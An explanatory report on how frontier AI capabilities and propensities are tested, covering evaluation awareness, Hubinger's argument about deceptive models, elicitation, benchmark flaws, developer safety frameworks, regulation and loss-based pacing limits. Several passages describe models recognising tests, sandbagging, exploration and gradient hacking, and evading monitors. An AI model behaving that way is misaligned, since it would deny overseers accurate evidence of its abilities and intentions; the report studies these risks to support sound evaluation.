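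Some developers report how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites such remarks in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them extremely rare in its experiments. These rates depend so much on the test that they are weak evidence of which model is more aware.

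A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* describes measurements of internal activity that suggested the model recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and 16% of a destructive coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations with Claude. A developer that counted only explicit mentions would probably miss many of these cases.

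It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When Anthropic reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests by altering its internal activity, the model was in some cases more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar experiments in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on their behaviour. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was sensible, since good behaviour in a test the model has recognised is weak evidence of how it would behave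 elsewhere.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns propensity. In a capability test, a model that recognises it is being tested could underperform, but it could also use what it knows about the test to cheat and score higher.

### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, asked in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) which tests would remain reliable if a model might be trying to deceive its testers. He distinguished four kinds of test, each relying on a different assumption.

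| Kind of test | What has to be true for the result to be reliable | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model's behaviour as it is | The model is not gaming the test | Capability and propensity |
| Rewarding success on the task during training, then testing | The model does not avoid every success that training could reward | Mainly capability |
| Training on correct examples of the task, then testing on similar ones | The model cannot interfere with how training changes it | Mainly capability |
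| Examining how the model works inside | Hubinger leaves this open | Propensity, if researchers can make it work |

A simple test does not penalise wrong answers, so a model that recognises the test is free to give any answer. Hubinger thinks the tester is at a disadvantage when trying to disguise a test, because a cautious model can assume that everything is a test until it sees convincing evidence otherwise, and checking such evidence can be much easier than faking it. The tester therefore needs some reason, beyond more tests of the same kind, to think that the model is not gaming the test.

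Training a model on the task before testing it makes underperforming much harder, because training corrects wrong answers. If the tester only rewards successes, the model could avoid correction by never succeeding, which Hubinger calls "exploration hacking". Training on correct examples removes that option. The model could then resist only by influencing how training changes it, which is known as "gradient hacking". Hubinger expects this to remain very difficult until models are well beyond human ability, except for models that can edit their own weights or record commitments in a database.

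The same training makes it impossible to test a model's propensity. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model would try to prevent its own shutdown. Training the model to do so would show whether it can, but the tester could no longer find out whether it would have tried without the training. Hubinger concludes that measuring propensity reliably will require understanding what happens inside models, and admits that nobody yet knows how to judge whether that understanding is good enough.

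The game run by Taylor and colleagues supports the main claim about capabilities, since training on correct examples brought out abilities that prompting did not. But they caution that abilities may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from a model that deliberately underperforms without being trained to. Their tests also had clear correct answers, whereas long, open-ended tasks provide fewer clear errors for training to correct.

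A more practical objection is that the tester needs correct examples of the task. Producing them would be hazardous for the most dangerous tasks, and none exist for a new kind of attack. Hubinger suggests starting with weak examples and then using rewards to improve performance. Using examples of a different, safer task is less promising. Taylor and colleagues found that this helped against a model that underperformed broadly, but not against one that underperformed selectively. Training on a safer task may therefore reveal a model's full ability at that task but leave the dangerous ability hidden.

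Ordinary capability tests may be more useful than Hubinger allows, particularly for models that are too weak to plan a deception. He thinks a tester who relies on them probably has to believe that the model has no awareness of its situation, and today's leading models would all fail that standard. But according to research by Nayan and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model could recognise a test and still answer as well as it can. This distinction does not help a developer decide whether a strong model is answering honestly.

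### What testers can do

Most of the accepted remedies involve putting more effort into drawing out a model's abilities. Developers can test a version without refusals, give it good tools and train it on the task. Taylor and colleagues recommend this training as the best short-term protection against sandbagging. AISI now tests models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and checks whether performance is still rising when the tokens run out. If it is, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability. AISI is also trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at small ones, which would make simple tests considerably more useful.

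A safety margin has to cover any capability that the tester's elicitation misses. AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to 14 hours. At one doubling every 4.7 months, this sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress. If a developer tested with the smaller budget and left a six-month margin, its model could already exceed the developer's limit for anyone willing to pay for the larger budget.

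Developers also need to retest models when the tools around them improve or prices fall, not only after new training runs. A developer about to release a model's weights has to do its most serious elicitation beforehand, because it will have no control over the model afterwards.

Publishing the test method lets readers see whether a model failed despite a thorough effort to draw out its abilities or failed only a quick check. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* asks developers to present a capability score as a lower bound and disclose the test conditions. McFadyen and colleagues want the disclosure to include the token budget and the number of attempts, and Li and colleagues would add a measure of how easily models recognise the test.

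### When a model looks more capable than it is

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. If test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data, its score partly reflects memory. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI explains that it stopped reporting results on that benchmark because they increasingly reflected how much of it a model had seen during training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but its own checks suggested that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are broken. Some reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones, so the errors can lower or raise a score. A model that can search the web during a test may also find the answers there.

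Narrow training can give a model a high score even if it has very little ability. One of Taylor and colleagues' tests was noughts and crosses, and after training on one winning game, most of the models won almost every time. They only had to repeat the moves from the example, because their opponent always played the same way. Repetition could also earn a high score on a hacking test with a fixed solution.

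A single lucky success can also make an unreliable model look reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

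Part of such a drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries in a row right only about 89% of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

This unreliability reduces danger more in some tasks than in others. It hardly hinders a hacker who can keep trying. But if a plan has 20 steps and one undetected mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete the plan only about 54% of the time.

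## How do simple tests fit into larger evaluation frameworks?

Because a test score can overstate or understate what a model can do, the largest AI developers don't base release decisions on a simple test alone. They run automated tests on each important model and pass worrying results to experts, who may take weeks to assess them. METR's template sets out the same two stages for smaller developers. This approach was most useful while models mostly scored low, because a low score could make the expert review unnecessary.

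### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one.

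No question set can directly measure "meaningful help to a novice", so OpenAI runs automated tests of proxies, which it calls scalable evaluations. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Before release, OpenAI runs all of these tests on every model the framework covers. The framework also covers agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they are a substantial advance, and older models whose conditions of use change, for example because OpenAI plans to publish the weights.

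The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. It can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean red-teaming by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by an outside organisation. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and a committee of the board oversees it.

OpenAI adopted this design because it was releasing better models more often, as advances in reasoning improved them without as much new training.

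The process is weakest when no test reaches its indicative threshold, because the group may then conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend nothing further. Suppose, with invented figures, that the simple tests flag 90% of the models that have reached High and 30% of those that have not, and that the experts then judge 90% of the flagged models correctly. Together, the two stages catch 81% of the High models and wrongly classify 3% of the others as High. The experts remove most of the false alarms, but they cannot raise the share of High models caught above 90%, because they never see the ones that the simple tests missed. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to check the scalable evaluations, but it would have to include models with low scores to find missed cases.

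OpenAI tests with the highest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses, but still treats the result as a lower bound. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from when the framework was released, objects that such tests are meant to find an upper bound. A developer can get one by adding a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of what better elicitation would have achieved, but OpenAI doesn't mention one. The closest it comes is considering a conservative upper estimate for a model that may be sandbagging. It should treat ordinary under-elicitation the same way, since AISI found a sevenfold difference in time horizon from the token budget alone.

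The critique also points out that the High threshold in biology does not specify how many novices the model must help, which could be anywhere from one in ten thousand to all of them. Because the definition is so loose, whether a model is judged to reach High depends largely on the indicative thresholds, which the framework does not publish.

### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, builds in a buffer by setting "alert thresholds" on its early-warning tests below its "critical capability levels", which resemble OpenAI's thresholds. DeepMind wants the alert to go off when a model is still below a critical level but might reach it before the next round of testing. Staff then assess how close the model is, with outside experts if necessary, and draw up a response plan.

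Gemini 2.5 Pro set off such an alert for hacking in 2025. DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a revision within a few months might, so it began testing more often and brought forward its work on safeguards. If DeepMind had used only one threshold, set at the critical level, the model would have passed. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, DeepMind reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

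Anthropic's policy has changed the most. The October 2024 version had an explicit first stage, in which staff checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had fully assessed. A fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months of improvements in elicitation, triggered a comprehensive assessment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and its policy now centres on periodic risk reports. Anthropic (2026) lists three further versions that took effect between 29 April and 8 July, ending with version 3.4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records changes since the previous report to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Frequent changes, even if they correct bad thresholds, make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has met the standard its developer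 set beforehand.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy described here | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3, September 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| Cheap stage | Automated tests with scores fixed in advance | Early-warning tests with alerts set below the critical level | Automated tests that contribute to a wider assessment |
| Slower stage | Deep dives when the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence | Expert analysis of how close the model is to the critical level | A written argument about risk, which outsiders may review |
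| Margin for missed ability | None stated | The gap between alert and critical level | Part of the argument about risk |

Simple tests are not enough to assess automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. A set of research problems can provide only weak evidence of this, because it depends on a whole company's progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on private company data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

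Anthropic announced five days later, on 10 November, that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this conclusion on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

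Under OpenAI's framework, either of two signs indicates Critical ability in the same field. One is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is that OpenAI achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A company that waited for the second sign would recognise Critical ability only after months of very fast progress. Anthropic avoids this delay by relying on forecasts, but an outsider can't check a forecast by rerunning a test.

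### Astra, from preliminary evidence to a decision

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in any field. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that this upcoming model might meet the threshold for hacking. If a model reached Critical, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for such a model. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before then, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document in August. The same article reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI was also pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

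OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran further evaluations. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided to release Astra with stronger safeguards against misuse and more work on alignment and monitoring.

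Short tests could not have supported that conclusion. An ordinary capture-the-flag exercise has a planted weakness and a known solution, while the Critical threshold concerns flaws that nobody knows about. Good scores on such exercises justify further testing, which has to use something closer to a real network. In AISI's later tests, Astra solved Zero Energy, a range with no planted weakness, in every completed run. This result fits OpenAI's judgment well.

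Anthropic took a similar approach in biology with Mythos 5.1. The company used specialists' ratings and planning exercises in addition to the virology test, on which the model far outscored experts. It released the model with two levels of safeguards.

In both cases, the company that built the model also decided what the evidence meant. For Astra, the company was also revising the rules when the model was already finished or nearly finished. A threshold is a better check on a developer when someone has worked out beforehand what should happen if a model crosses it.

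### Tripwires and limit evaluations

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to connect cheap tests to dangerous abilities in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, December 2024). A tripwire capability is an ability that should trigger strong and possibly expensive protections as soon as a model has it. One of his examples is the ability to guide a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon.

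Karnofsky pairs each tripwire with a limit evaluation, the hardest test that anyone could realistically run for the relevant ability. This test should come close enough to the real danger that people who disagree about AI risk would all take the result seriously. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test of this type, a human uplift trial in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack.

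A limit evaluation is far too slow to run on every model, but a developer can use it to calibrate a quicker test by running both on the same model. If the model clearly fails the limit evaluation, its score on the quicker test becomes a reference point, and a later model that scores no higher probably lacks the ability too. Once a model scores well above the reference point, the developer needs to run a new limit evaluation.

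The 2025 laboratory trial is the closest biology has come to this. It included o3, which had scored 43.8% on the virology test. If the trial had been large enough to rule out a worrying benefit to novices, developers would have had some grounds for clearing later models that scored below about 44%. The best models now score close to 60%, so they would not be covered. This approach would also have depended on how well the virology test tracks practical help. For example, a model might match o3's overall score but be better at reading photographs of failed cell cultures.

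Under this scheme, developers have little time to respond once a model passes the limit evaluation, because the model already has the dangerous ability. They would need to set their quick tests to give a warning well before that, as DeepMind's alerts are meant to. The incidents of July 2026 showed that the hardest realistic hacking tests can also be dangerous to run.

### What do law and official guidance ask for?

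The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, and to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-offence; and harmful manipulation.

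Under the Code, developers run lighter evaluations, which may be fully automated, at trigger points during a model's life. Before release, they must complete a full assessment. This includes rigorous model evaluations, modelling of how harm could occur, and an estimate of its likelihood and severity, and in most cases it involves independent outside evaluators. For a new leading model, even a very low score on a question set would not meet this requirement on its own.

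The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice allows a developer to do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The developer must also have no reason to expect new routes to harm, or differences in the model's design, tools or safeguards that would raise the risk. The Code therefore accepts simple tests for comparing models, provided that someone has properly assessed the earlier model.

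California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and test for them, but it does not prescribe any particular test. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also assess the risks of using models inside the company. A company could in principle comply by publishing and following a framework that relied heavily on one question set, provided that it did not mislead anyone about the risk. Critics could still hold the company to that framework, as Stein-Perlman did with xAI's limit on dishonesty.

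The law also uses training compute to define which models count, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer operations than that. If Anthropic's figure includes all the training that the law counts, highly capable models could fall below the threshold. A cheap capability test would catch such models, which is a good argument for using these tests to decide which models need a closer look.

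The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) discusses capability tests in two drafts of voluntary guidance. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, revised in January 2025, starts with who might misuse a model and how, and treats capability tests as one source of evidence about that risk. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from January 2026, covers simple tests themselves. It recommends that evaluators decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, record how they ran it, and analyse and report the results carefully. A company that followed all of the second draft's advice when running a biology quiz could still have to do most of the work described in the first.

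### When low scores run out

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had been confident in releasing its models because of their limitations. Its tests had found none capable enough to pose a severe risk in areas such as biology or hacking, even without safeguards. It added that this would soon change, and sixteen months later it classed Astra as Critical.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that the whole industry faces this problem. Companies justify their releases partly by citing upper bounds on risk, but fewer and fewer tests are still hard enough to establish one for the best models. The post considers testing models on unsolved problems. Such a test can't saturate in the ordinary way, and its answers can't be in the training data. But failing to settle a mathematical conjecture is poor evidence that a model can't help with an attack, and by December 2026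 AI had settled several famous conjectures.

Once a developer accepts that a model may have a dangerous ability, it has to argue that the ability won't lead to harm, which requires different evidence. Under OpenAI's framework, a developer concerned about malicious users can claim that the model reliably refuses, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the model might cause harm itself, the developer can claim that it shares human values, follows the intent of its instructions, works under effective oversight, or lacks the access to do damage. The developer can also claim that the model cannot act autonomously, which is a narrower use of the inability argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, says that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a weapon depends on its safeguards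 and how developers test them.

Simple tests can provide evidence for some of these claims. For example, developers can repeatedly attack a model's refusals and track how often the attacks succeed from one version to the next. But simple tests are a poor way to establish a model's values. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI for suggesting that behavioural testing could establish them, because a hostile model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. A model that took such an action once in a million tasks, on average, would have a 99% chance of completing 10,000 test tasks without taking one.

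Anthropic's August risk report contains a fuller argument. Its section on misalignment has eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is a claim of inability. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely. A later claim is that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist, so they offer some protection if the earlier claim is wrong. For example, if the chance of such misalignment were 2% and safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the combined risk would be 0.8%. Those numbers are invented, and honest estimates are hard to make. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

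In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse after release. The earlier protections matter because a model could do harm inside the company before it is tested for release.

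Companies have also begun to let in outside assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's 2025 framework had promised outside evaluation only when the company thought a release warranted it.

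METR's review of Anthropic suggests how useful this access can be. Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR's published review concluded that the early-warning threshold might already have been crossed, a conclusion that Anthropic had not reached and that no outsider could have reached by questioning a public chatbot. The arrangement still depends on the company's consent, and few organisations have the staff to do the work.

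### Could one number set the pace?

A recent proposal would rely on a measurement even simpler than a question set. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The usual formula is

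*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ,

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to about 50%.

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity (another way of expressing loss) and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. These limits have an advantage over the tests in a company's framework because loss reflects general progress in prediction, whereas somebody has to foresee a dangerous ability before writing a test for it. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further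 transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them.

Developers could use loss to judge when to be careful, but they cannot tell from a loss of 0.69 whether a model can break into a power company or help a novice grow a virus. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

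OpenAI published the loss of 13 models alongside the proposal, measured on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall of 0.1 would have taken four and a half years at the old rate but takes under eight months at the new one, so a limit that looked distant might be close within a year. However, the recent trend is based on few models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that OpenAI's set of unseen text is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement.

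Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one company's system splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300. Their losses per token are then 0.90 and 0.69, so the second model appears to have entered Pachocki's danger window while the first is far from it. Developers could correct for this by dividing total loss by the number of characters, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting would not be hard, but developers would also need to agree on which text to use.

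Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a limit on loss alone would not account for whatever that stage adds.

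Kaplan's best evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Faisal gives the figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Loss therefore has the same weakness as a poorly elicited test. Kaplan regards loss as a guide to the least a model can do, but a pacing rule must be based on the most it can do.

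Kaplan worries that a limit would also lead companies to pretrain smaller models and train them further with reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought a developer could easily worsen a model's loss while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that a rule covering only pretraining is not enough. Stein-Perlman objected more fundamentally to any limit on finished models, because companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited and could advance very quickly once the limit lifted or someone stole their work. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models.

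Kaplan proposes replacing a limit on loss with three measurements: a capability score taken once all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results for models that outsiders cannot use.

The first of these brings simple tests back in a combined form. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index places many benchmarks and models on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. In the usual form of this method, a model of capability *C* should score

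1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where α sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Pooling the tests makes the result less dependent on any one of them and lets evaluators replace a saturated benchmark without starting again. It does not correct errors that affect the whole set, such as a small token budget or a model that holds back on everything. Under a pacing rule a developer would also gain from a low score, since it could then keep training, so the auditors would have to check how hard it had tried to get a high one.
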